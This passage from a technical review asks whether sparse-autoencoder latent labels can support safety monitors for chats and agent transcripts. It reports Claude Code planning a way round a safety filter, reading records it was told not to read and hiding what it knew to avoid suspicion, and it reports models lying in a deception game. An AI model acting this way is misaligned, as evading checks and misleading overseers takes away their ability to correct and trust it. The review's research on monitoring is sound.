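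People found the hypotheses much harder to use. Three experts had judged most of the hypotheses from grouped latents clear and helpful, but in a test with 32 volunteers, only 7 of the 12 hypotheses based on latents raised accuracy above the 48% baseline. One hypothesis about errors with tools lowered accuracy by 23 points. The volunteers gave only 277 answers across 18 hypotheses, so the result for any single hypothesis is noisy.

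The team could check two latents against the text, and a keyword search confirmed both. One fired when the agent sent duplicate messages, which the training encouraged because it gave a small reward for each message, and the other fired when the agent wrote duplicate diary entries, which the training did not reward. By reading examples, the team also found a latent for correctly using the tool that ends a phase. Its activity diverged between a successful training run and a failed one about three batches before the rewards did. Latents can evidently track specific events in agent transcripts, at least when their descriptions come from the same kind of transcript.

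### Labelled latents in Claude's transcripts

Anthropic has measured the activations of labelled latents inside the agent that produced the transcripts. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a dictionary trained on a version of the model from partway through its later training. The researchers used pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on a task. They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set.

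As in the "deleting files" example, some of these flags were unhelpful because a latent could fire when Claude was reading about a concept or writing fiction in which a character mentioned it. A second Claude system sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters of such cases before looking for worrying behaviour. The card doesn't give the number of clusters removed, so it provides no estimate of how often a label named the right topic but misrepresented what Claude was doing.

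In separate investigations, the researchers read latents in sessions where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had overstepped its instructions or permissions. Two of these sessions suggest that some labels apply to actions as well as words. In one, a safety filter stopped Claude from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and Claude planned a way around the block. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired while it wrote a comment that mentioned none of these things. In the other, Claude was told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying latent was active when it wrote the search. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion fired as Claude disguised how precisely it knew the answer.

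The second case is fairly persuasive because the change occurs within a single transcript. Still, the researchers chose these sessions because Claude had misbehaved in them, and they could see the labels while interpreting the sessions. The card doesn't report how often the same latents fired during ordinary work.

Anthropic also compared the latents with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. In the permissions case, its descriptions suggested that Claude regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check but didn't show that Claude considered it wrong. The label "policy violation" may therefore have described the action accurately while wrongly implying that Claude meant to do wrong.

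Labels were a worse guide to the effects of increasing or decreasing a latent. In one coding session, Claude lacked the credentials it needed and searched the computer's memory for them. Increasing a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" made Claude search less, often because it stopped and refused. Decreasing it also reduced the searching, but Claude then carried on with the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky act and a sense that the act is bad. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one suppressed it.

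The effects of individual latents also often changed during training, and the researchers struggled to link changes in behaviour to changes in how active particular latents were.

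## Can a safety monitor rely on these labels?

Anthropic's researchers already knew something had gone wrong when they read latents in Claude's coding sessions, and they could set aside a misleading label. A safety monitor runs on every message, and a person or another program acts on its alarms, for example by blocking a reply. Researchers build such monitors from a model's activations in three main ways.

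- An alarm on one latent. Someone searches the labels for, say, "requests for dangerous instructions" and raises an alarm whenever that latent fires above a threshold.
- A probe on several latents. Researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless messages and train a classifier on the latents that best separate them.
- A probe on raw activations. The classifier learns from the same examples but reads the activations directly, without a dictionary.

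Only the single-latent alarm depends directly on a label, so if the label is wrong, it detects the wrong thing. A probe on several latents, like the probes that predict an agent's tool calls, is trained on examples and can work even if all the latents' labels are wrong. But the single-latent alarm can be set up without collecting examples, which matters most for behaviour that is rare or hard to provoke, such as deliberate deception.

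### Lies that labelled latents missed

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether alarms of this kind detect lying in *The Secret Agenda*. They wrote the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the model the game, and all 38 models tested lied at least once.

They then checked Gemma Scope latents on examples of these lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive on most of the examples. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

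The labels may still be accurate. A latent for deception and betrayal could fire on a novel about an unfaithful husband, but a player who falsely claims to be a Liberal doesn't mention deception. In that case, the mistake would be to treat a topic label as a description of what the model is doing. The study can't settle this, because its samples were small and it doesn't report how often each latent fired on honest answers.

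The same researchers had more success without labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and the overall pattern of active latents differed between prompts that led to a trade and those that led to a refusal. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they could reflect the wording of the prompts rather than dishonesty.

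Searching by label can also miss a latent that would have worked. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the latent that best detected places in Italy. The best one had an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith and colleagues also compared latents with raw activations in their March 2025 work on detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even when a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing.

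The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests hidden in four kinds of jailbreak. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request has. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless prompt, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request. A monitor that only checked for alarming words would therefore miss hidden harmful requests and flag harmless prompts.

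The probe on raw activations was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't separate even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training prompts and were almost perfect on held-out prompts of the same kind, but their performance dropped noticeably more on the new prompts than the raw-activation probe's did. The team had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

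These conditions also favoured single latents, because the researchers chose the latents by how well they separated the training prompts. A latent chosen only by its label couldn't have separated those prompts better than the best of these did.

The original dictionaries, Gemma Scope's for the chat model, were trained on text without assistant replies. Fine-tuning them on chat rollouts closed about half of the gap to the raw probe, so the training text explains only part of the problem.

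To measure how much the dictionary discards before anyone selects a latent, the team also trained a probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. The table gives the resulting drop in performance, apparently in AUROC.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

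A loss of 0.048 lowers the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe then misranks about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, instead of one in 1,000. The loss on familiar prompts was 0.0018, so someone who had tested only on those would have concluded that the dictionary kept everything important.

Smith and colleagues suspect a combination of causes. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, the dictionary may lack some of them, and accidental patterns may have latents just as clear as those for meaningful patterns. Partly because of this result, the team gave research on dictionaries a lower priority.

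### Do latents do better on other tasks?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tested whether adding probes on 16 or 128 latents to a set of five ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, first choosing from the five ordinary methods alone and then from the set with latent probes added.

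With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a latent probe on 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Latent probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They did worse than ordinary probes when some training answers were wrong or the test text differed from the training text. They beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets. Using latents from the whole prompt instead of only the last token raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the researchers also gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole prompt.

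Most of these tests used the base version of Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary made for it, so moving to a chat model can't explain why the latents did worse there. A monitor built from latents may be at a disadvantage even before the text changes.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by two of the researchers, objected that even a perfect dictionary might do worse than the raw probe in this comparison. Every task used the same layer, and a complicated property might need more latents than the SAE probe was allowed to use. The objection is a fair reason not to generalize the results to all dictionaries, but someone choosing a monitor would still do better with the raw probe.

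#### Answerable questions

Raw probes don't always transfer well either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) tested whether latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 show that a question can be answered from the information given. They selected latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, then tested them on four other datasets.

On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the raw probe about 90%. At layer 31, both did well on equations with missing variables. A few latents matched the raw probe on another set of passages, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The raw probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where some latents worked reasonably well. Combining latents improved on the best single latent only on SQuAD.

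At layer 20, the dictionary contained good latents for several of the other datasets, but they weren't the ones the researchers had selected using SQuAD. A monitor can therefore fail even when a suitable latent exists, because nobody can identify it without examples of the new kind of text. The researchers didn't test whether they could have found the suitable latents from their labels.

#### Newer comparisons

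Research from 2026 is more mixed. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained two lie detectors for Gemma 2 27B on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. One read raw activations, and the other read latents from a dictionary trained on the base model with pretraining text. They tested both detectors on four other kinds of lie. The last column gives the AUROC for a probe that was trained on part of each test set and read latents after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

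| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Latents | Latents, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores in the bottom row mean the probes usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Latents and raw activations failed similarly. The right-hand column suggests the latents still contained useful information, but the pattern learned from one kind of lie didn't carry over to another.

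Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. Fomin trained probes on raw activations and on sparse autoencoder latents, holding out one dataset at a time for testing. Raw activations did better on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838, but latents did better on Gemma 3 27B, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%. The raw Llama probe had scored 0.996 on the usual test, in which the training and test sets both include examples from every dataset.

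So the better kind of probe varies with the model. A good score also doesn't show that the latents are the concepts the model uses. Even the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.69 on a benchmark for such probes, compared with 0.72 for normal dictionaries.

### Two monitors built on latents

The strongest practical case for latents comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in them because it sells interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, put into use to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents.

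Goodfire built probes to find personal data in real messages, but for privacy reasons it had to train them on synthetic ones. Some probes used raw activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and another used the 32,768 latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on English and Japanese web text. On real messages, the latent probe found more of the personal data than any raw-activation probe. A small DeBERTa language model, fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the latent probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and better at finding at least half of each item.

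This is good evidence that latents from web text can be useful on users' messages. But phone numbers are common on web pages, so a dictionary trained on web text is likely to learn latents for them, and they look much the same in messages. Harmful intent is a harder case because it is less common on web pages and looks less alike in the two kinds of text. Goodfire also doesn't report which latents the probe used or whether their labels were right.

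The company was surprised that probes on latents did better than probes on raw activations. It suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because it classified single tokens, used a smaller dictionary and included a lot of Japanese text. On English alone, the raw probes did better, at least on synthetic data, which fits the explanation about Japanese.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, used latents to stop harmful replies while a model is still writing them. They compared each latent's highest activation in safe and unsafe conversations and gave it the score

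$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{unsafe} - \mu_j^{safe}}{\sigma_j^{unsafe} + \sigma_j^{safe}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. They kept the 32 latents with the highest scores and added up their activations on each new token, weighted by $s_j$. Nobody needed to read a label or mark which tokens were harmful.

The method averaged an F1 of 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on replies, compared with 84.4 and 77.0 for the best streaming monitors trained in the usual way. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The main tests used activations from Qwen3Guard, a model already trained to recognise harmful text, which may have made detection easier. Fang and colleagues don't compare the latents with a probe on the same model's raw activations, so it's unclear how much the dictionary contributed.

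The paper is also inconsistent about where its dictionary came from, which makes its headline scores weak evidence for transfer. It presents base-model dictionaries as sufficient, but its description of the experiments mentions training one on Qwen3Guard.

### Finding faults in datasets

Labels have been more useful for checking the data behind a monitor than for raising alarms. For example, a question-mark latent exposed an accidental difference between Smith and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that difference probably helped their raw probe too, since the probe could have learned to rely on it.

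Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI texts. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two quite well, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, another latent helped them find sentences that annotators had wrongly marked as correct. They later found both problems with ordinary probes too, but the latents and their labels had made the search easier.

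Fomin used latents to look for such accidents systematically, comparing each latent's weight in the full probe with its weight when one dataset was left out. A latent counted as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset removed at least half of its weight. Of the 50 most influential latents, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a stricter cutoff to 56% with a looser one. Removing the shortcuts hardly changed the probe's performance, so other latents must have carried much the same information.

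A wrong label does little harm when a researcher is comparing prompts. A researcher who sees the label "question marks" can read the prompts and find out within minutes whether they differ in that way. A wrong label can do more harm in a safety monitor, because the monitor acts on thousands of messages that nobody will read.

### When an alarm fires too often

Suppose that a service receives a million messages and 1,000 of them are harmful. A latent labelled "harmful request" catches 900. Whether the alarm is usable depends on how often the latent fires on the other 999,000 messages. If $p$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the latent catches and $f$ the share of harmless messages that activate it, then

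$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Harmless messages that activate the latent | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as measured on web text | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 2%, after chat formatting | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

These numbers are invented, but the false-alarm rate could rise from 0.1% to 2% if control tokens push the latent over its threshold on a few ordinary messages. The latent still responds to 90% of harmful requests and stays off for 98% of harmless ones, but reviewers would now have to read about 23 flagged messages, rather than two, to find one that is harmful.

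A monitor with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of harmless messages score higher than every harmful one, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.999, the same as for Smith and colleagues' raw probe. But if 1,000 in a million messages are harmful, catching them all would also mean flagging 999 harmless ones. A high F1 on a benchmark can be even more misleading. A monitor that catches 84% of harmful items and flags 16% of harmless ones has an F1 of 84 if the test contains equal numbers of each. With one harmful message in 1,000, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

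In Fomin's results, the rate of false alarms varied widely between kinds of harmless text. With a fixed threshold and each dataset left out of training in turn, the latent probes for Llama flagged 0.2% of Dolly, a set of general questions and instructions, but 14.3% of emails from Enron, a former energy company. The rate for raw probes varied similarly, from 0.4% to 17.4%.

False alarms waste reviewers' time, but they are easy to notice. Reviewers can see that most of the flagged messages are harmless, and can then raise the threshold or stop using the latent.

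### When a latent stays silent

Reviewers don't see the harmful messages that a monitor misses. Suppose the latent in the example now catches only 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages. Alarms fall from 1,899 to 1,099, and reviewers confirm 100 harmful messages instead of 900. They would see the same drop if users had started sending fewer harmful messages.

A monitor can miss a concept because the dictionary has no latent for it, as with refusal in the small Qwen dictionary trained on the Pile. It can also miss some cases because a different latent fires on them instead. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this as feature absorption. When one concept implies another, as India implies Asia, a dictionary can use one active latent instead of two by learning one for India and one for "Asia except India".

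The same could happen to a monitor. If almost every request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, one latent for such requests can represent both the topic and the harm. The latent labelled "harmful request" would then miss bomb-making requests but still fire on requests about fraud and poison. Its top examples would all be harmful requests, so the label would look correct despite the missed cases.

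In a real example with a harmless concept, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its label correctly described the texts that activated it, but a reader couldn't tell from the label that the latent would miss the phrase in another language.

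The label doesn't show how sensitive the latent is. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this on texts similar to the latent's activating examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures it by rewriting texts without changing their meaning, but warns that some latents are supposed to respond to particular words. Neither approach can show whether a latent fires on harmful requests that don't resemble any of its activating examples.

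A latent may also fail to activate on a harmful request because it tracks the model's decision to refuse rather than the harm in the request. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this for monitors on raw activations in 15 chat models. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At the last template token before the reply, the monitors flagged 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. But the monitors closely tracked whether each model was about to refuse, and part of their advantage came from refusals that the researchers' list of refusal phrases had missed.

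Monitors that read the last token of the user's message depended much less on the model's decision, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. Mishra and colleagues didn't test dictionary latents, but their result is a reason for caution about latents like those in Qwen that fire on control tokens after a harmful request. If such a latent represents a plan to refuse, a jailbreak that makes the model comply could also stop the latent from firing, just when the monitor is needed.

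#### Silence in a safety argument

Developers may want to cite the fact that a latent didn't fire as evidence that a model or conversation is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of harmful messages the latent catches. In the example, one message in 1,000 is harmful. If the latent catches 90% of harmful messages and rarely fires on harmless ones, only about one in 10,000 of the messages it doesn't fire on is harmful, a tenfold reduction in risk. If it catches 10%, about nine in 10,000 are harmful, which is barely lower than the rate among all messages.

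Researchers need to measure a monitor's catch rate on text similar to what it will screen. In Fomin's tests, the latent probes caught 92.9% of the requests in one collection of harmful prompts, AdvBench, but only 36.2% in another, HarmBench. Raw probes had a similar gap, catching 90.8% and 42.8%. Training a probe requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which researchers can also use to estimate how much the probe misses. An alarm based on a feature label can be used without any examples, but researchers then can't estimate its catch rate.

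If a latent's catch rate has been measured, its inactivity can support a limited claim, such as that English requests for dangerous instructions are unlikely among the messages that passed. It can't show that a model has no intention to deceive, because the latent may represent talk about deception instead. A catch rate measured on ordinary messages also doesn't apply to requests that people keep rewriting until one gets through.

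When more latents stay silent, that adds less evidence that a message is harmless than it would if the latents missed harmful messages independently. Ten independent latents that each missed 10% of harmful messages would all miss only one in ten billion. But latents from one dictionary share its training text. If that text contained too few harmful requests for the dictionary to learn the concept, all ten could miss the same message.

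## How can a label be tested and repaired for new kinds of text?

A label is a prediction about which texts make its latent fire, so researchers can test it on a sample of the target text, such as chats or agent transcripts. No standard test exists, but recent labelling papers contain all the parts of one. If a label fails, writing a new one takes little work. Retraining the dictionary on the new text takes more work, and researchers then need to recheck every label.

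### A test for one latent

The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on the target text in its usual format and record how strongly the latent fires on each token. Keep half of the conversations for scoring. From the other half, take passages at every level of activation, from the weakest to the strongest, along with some where the latent stays off.
2. Have a labelling model write a fresh label from those passages. Don't show it the old label, because it might simply repeat it.
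3. Give a second model each label in turn and have it predict how strongly the latent fires on passages from the held-back conversations. Compare its predictions with the true activations.
4. Have a model write new chats that fit the old label, and count how many of them make the latent fire.

Passages from one conversation share names and phrases. Splitting the text by conversation rather than by passage keeps a label from scoring well just because it mentions those names or phrases.

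Agent transcripts are harder to sample because they are long. Yan and colleagues cut their Diplomacy games into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens before running them through Gemma. Most of these windows leave out the system prompt and the start of the game, so a latent that depends on either may behave differently. To test labels for an agent's own latents, it is safer to run the whole transcript through the model and cut out passages afterwards.

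A fresh label can also score higher just because a better model wrote it. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several sets of Neuronpedia labels for Llama-3.1-8B by having a model write texts from them. At one layer, 34% of the texts based on GPT-4o mini's labels strongly activated the labeled latent, compared with 54% for GPT-5's labels. A fair test would compare the fresh chat label with a web label written by the same model with the same method.

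The fourth step uses texts chosen to fit the label to find cases where the latent fails to fire. Passages chosen by activation can't reveal these failures because they include only text the latent fires on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, a model wrote texts so similar to a latent's activating examples that people couldn't tell them apart. Many latents with a clear meaning still often failed to fire on the new texts, and the problem got worse, on average, as dictionaries got wider. A label can therefore fail this step even if it accurately describes everything that activates the latent.

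The new chats should use the model's own chat template. Some should ask for what the label describes and others should only mention it, since a latent may respond to only one of the two. If the latent seems to respond to the layout, a format-swap test can check that.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also write near misses, which are texts that fall just outside the label and shouldn't activate the latent. Their label for what activates a latent passes only if at least 80% of the matching texts activate it and at least 80% of the near misses don't.

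### Keep, narrow or replace

The numbers in this table are invented. The scores are correlations between predicted and true activations. The fifth column shows how many of 20 new chats written from the old label activated the latent.

| Old label | Old label on web text | Old label on chats | Fresh label on chats | New chats that fire | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 18 | Keep |
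| Medical advice | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 7 | Narrow to "medicine doses" |
| Recipes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 17 | Replace with the broader "step-by-step instructions" |
| Legal language | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 1 | Replace with "rules for the assistant" |
| Museums | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2 | Use no label |

The "apologies" label stays because the fresh label hardly improves on it and the latent fires on most of the new chats. The "medical advice" label is too broad, since the latent fired on only seven of the new chats and all seven mentioned doses. The "recipes" label is too narrow, since the latent fires on nearly every recipe but also on instructions for assembling furniture. The "legal language" label is unrelated to what the latent does in chats. For "museums", even the fresh label fails, so the latent may not have a single meaning in chats.

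Twenty chats are enough to tell the first two rows apart, but not to reliably detect much smaller differences. With 18 of 20, the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%, and with 7 of 20, from about 15% to 59%. A difference between 14 and 17 could easily be due to chance.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a label that was too broad. A latent in Qwen3-4B was labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it fired on "can't" and stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't". Its top examples presumably all contained "can't", which also fits the broader label.

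### Choosing a score

Smith and colleagues score labels much as in the third step. A model predicts the latent's highest activation in each passage on a coarse scale, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the true values. Han and colleagues use the Pearson correlation over single tokens instead.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation matters when a few activations are much stronger than the rest. Suppose the true activations on four passages are 0, 1, 2 and 40, and the model predicts 0, 2, 1 and 10. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the one strong passage dominates it. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.80 because the model swapped the two weak passages. Labels tend to fail first on weak activations, so the Spearman correlation is more likely to reveal a problem.

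Neither correlation shows whether a latent would make a usable alarm. A latent that fires at 5 on every harmless message and at 6 on every apology could score very well under the label "apologies", but an alarm that sounds whenever the latent fires would also sound on every harmless message.

#### Weighting by frequency

To judge a whole dictionary, researchers usually average the scores of a random sample of its latents, and each latent counts equally. Smith and colleagues point out that this can mislead, because the latents a reader meets in a text are mostly the ones that fire often. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by its frequency:

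$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the label score of latent $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which it fires. Suppose 990 latents each fire on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.8, while ten each fire on 10% of tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is 0.16, because about ten times as many badly labelled latents as well-labelled ones fire on a typical token.

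A test on chats should weight each label by how often its latent fires in chats. A latent that fires on every turn marker might hardly ever fire on a web page, so web frequencies would give its label almost no weight. When Smith's team compared dictionaries for chat models, their weighting gave more influence to latents that are common in chats.

Rare latents barely affect the weighted average, and many of them matter for safety. A latent for bomb-making requests could have a useless label without changing the average, so it needs a separate test.

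Dictionary training can also reduce the number of very frequent latents. McDougall and colleagues penalized them when training Gemma Scope 2 and found that the penalty could remove every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. But they left special tokens out of that count, and their evaluations use pretraining text unless they say otherwise, so some latents could still fire that often in chats.

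### What newer methods reveal about old labels

Han and colleagues built an AI agent that tests its own labels. It starts with four guesses at a latent's label, based on the latent's ten strongest examples on Neuronpedia. For each guess, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent, runs the sentence through the model, and keeps, revises or drops the guess depending on the result.

They compared its labels with ones made by Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten random latents from each of four layers in three models. A new text counted as a success if it activated the latent at least half as strongly as the highest activation in the latent's top ten examples. The table gives averages over the four layers.

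| Model | New texts that succeed, Neuronpedia | New texts that succeed, SAGE | Correlation, Neuronpedia | Correlation, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Labels from Neuronpedia's method predicted activations on existing examples nearly as well as the agent's labels did, but they were much worse as instructions for writing new text that activates the latent. A good score on examples like those a label came from therefore doesn't show that the label describes what actually activates the latent, so it isn't enough reason to trust the label on chats.

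The success rates are low partly because the test is strict. A text that activates the latent at 40% of its maximum counts as a failure, even though the label may be roughly right. The comparison also favours the agent, which had already practised on a very similar task.

The GPT-OSS latents appear to come from the same public set as those in Tatsat and Shater's study of tool calls. At layer 23, only 12% of the texts written from Neuronpedia-style labels succeeded. This figure is rough because it covers ten latents, but it adds to the doubts about applying those labels to agent transcripts.

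He, Zhao and colleagues show two cases in which text written from a Neuronpedia label didn't activate the latent at all.

| Model and latent | Neuronpedia label | What did activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31, latent 1943 | Coding syntax and web development | Text about the Dart programming language |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15, latent 31936 | Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | Film titles containing the word "Hates" |

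The paper presents these cases to illustrate its method, with just one text per label, so they don't show how common such failures are. But in both cases, the text that worked activated the latent more strongly than anything in Neuronpedia's records (135.5 against 80.6 for the Gemma latent, and 12.4 against 3.0 for the Llama one). The corpus behind the labels therefore lacked some of the latents' strongest triggers.

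#### Labels from a latent's direction or effects

The new labels in those two cases came from a model that describes a latent from its decoder direction, without any example texts. He, Zhao and colleagues insert that direction into a language model's activations and train the model to describe it. In the first round, they train the model to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. In later rounds, the model generates several labels for each latent, another model writes texts from them, and training favours labels whose texts activate the latent strongly.

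This method's labels had a success rate of 58% at the Llama layer where GPT-5's labels had 54%. A possible drawback is that training rewards a proposed label for the highest activation that any of its texts produces, so a label that names one strong trigger can score higher than one that covers everything the latent responds to. "Film titles containing 'Hates'" may be such a label.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also train a model to describe decoder directions, but without the rounds of feedback. In their best setup, which used the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, a judge found that 52–80% of the descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's labels, depending on how they chose the latents. For the last layer they tested in the 1B model, agreement was only 4–11%. Neuronpedia's labels came from top examples, so agreement with them can't show that either description is right.

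A method that reads only the decoder direction gives the same label whatever text the latent fires on, so it can't detect that a latent has started to fire on greetings as well as apologies. But it is fast. Meng and colleagues' model could describe the latents of a second dictionary for the same layer without further training, and 56–66% of those descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's. Researchers who have just retrained a dictionary could use such a model to draft its labels.

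Liu and colleagues write separate labels for what activates a latent and what it promotes, then a third that connects the two. Of the 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B with reliable labels of the first two kinds, 29% had labels that described the same concept. Another 64% had labels that described different but related concepts, such as a latent that fires on tourism and promotes place names like Malibu. The researchers couldn't establish a connection for the other 7%. Keeping the labels separate would help with chats, where a latent can fire in different places than it did on pretraining text but have the same effect, or fire in the same places but have a different effect.

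Their agent can also look for words that activate a latent without using a corpus, by placing each word in the model's vocabulary after a short opening such as "The". Labels developed from this starting point had a final score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those developed from Neuronpedia's examples. But a single word can't activate a latent that fires at the end of a harmful request. The agent can change the surrounding text, so it could in principle put whole requests into a chat template.

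None of these four papers reports scores for its labels on conversations or agent transcripts. Their tests use Neuronpedia's examples, single words, and short texts written by language models. Neuronpedia's examples for GPT-OSS include some chats, but Han and colleagues don't score those separately. The methods would be easy to apply to chats because they require only a way to run text through the model.

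### Repairing the dictionary

A new label can't help if the dictionary has no latent for the concept, as with refusal in the small Qwen dictionary trained on the Pile. In that case, the dictionary needs to be trained on different text.

The repair that takes the least compute is to fine-tune an existing dictionary on the new model's activations. In the July 2024 transfer test, the base dictionary for Mistral-7B was trained on 5 million more tokens, using activations from the chat model. Training the chat model's own dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million. Fine-tuning raised the variance explained on the chat model, outliers included, from 32.2% to 65.4%, nearly as high as for the dictionary trained from scratch. The fine-tuned dictionary used fewer latents per token than the one trained from scratch (86 against 101) but raised the loss slightly more (0.11 against 0.08).

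This fixed the mismatch between the models but not between the kinds of text, because all 5 million tokens came from the Pile. The researchers suggested training on the chat model's own replies as a next step.

The first Gemma Scope chat dictionaries had much the same limit, since Lieberum and colleagues trained them from scratch on 4 or 8 billion tokens of pretraining documents wrapped in a chat template. They left out the tokens that open the user's turn because these have unusually large activations and are identical in every document. Since the dictionaries weren't trained on those tokens, their labels shouldn't be trusted there.

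Smith's team later compared ways to train on real chat data, including the model's replies. They retrained some dictionaries from scratch and fine-tuned others, starting either from the base model's dictionaries or from the template-wrapped ones. Every version improved detection of harmful requests by about the same amount. They recommend fine-tuning because it is easiest.

They also tried latent resampling, which resets a random share of the latents before fine-tuning, in case all the latents were already in use and none were free to learn chat concepts. Resampling brought no clear benefit for detection and lowered the label scores. The team suggests that fine-tuning may have been too short to train the new latents as well as the ones they replaced had been trained. Without resampling, dictionaries that started from the base model's dictionaries had slightly better label scores than those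 that started from the template-wrapped ones.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, follows this recipe, fine-tuning on Gemma 3's own replies to prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every dictionary for a base model has a chat counterpart, in all five model sizes. To find latents linked to a behaviour, the announcement recommends the versions with about 262,000 latents and 30 to 60 active at a time.

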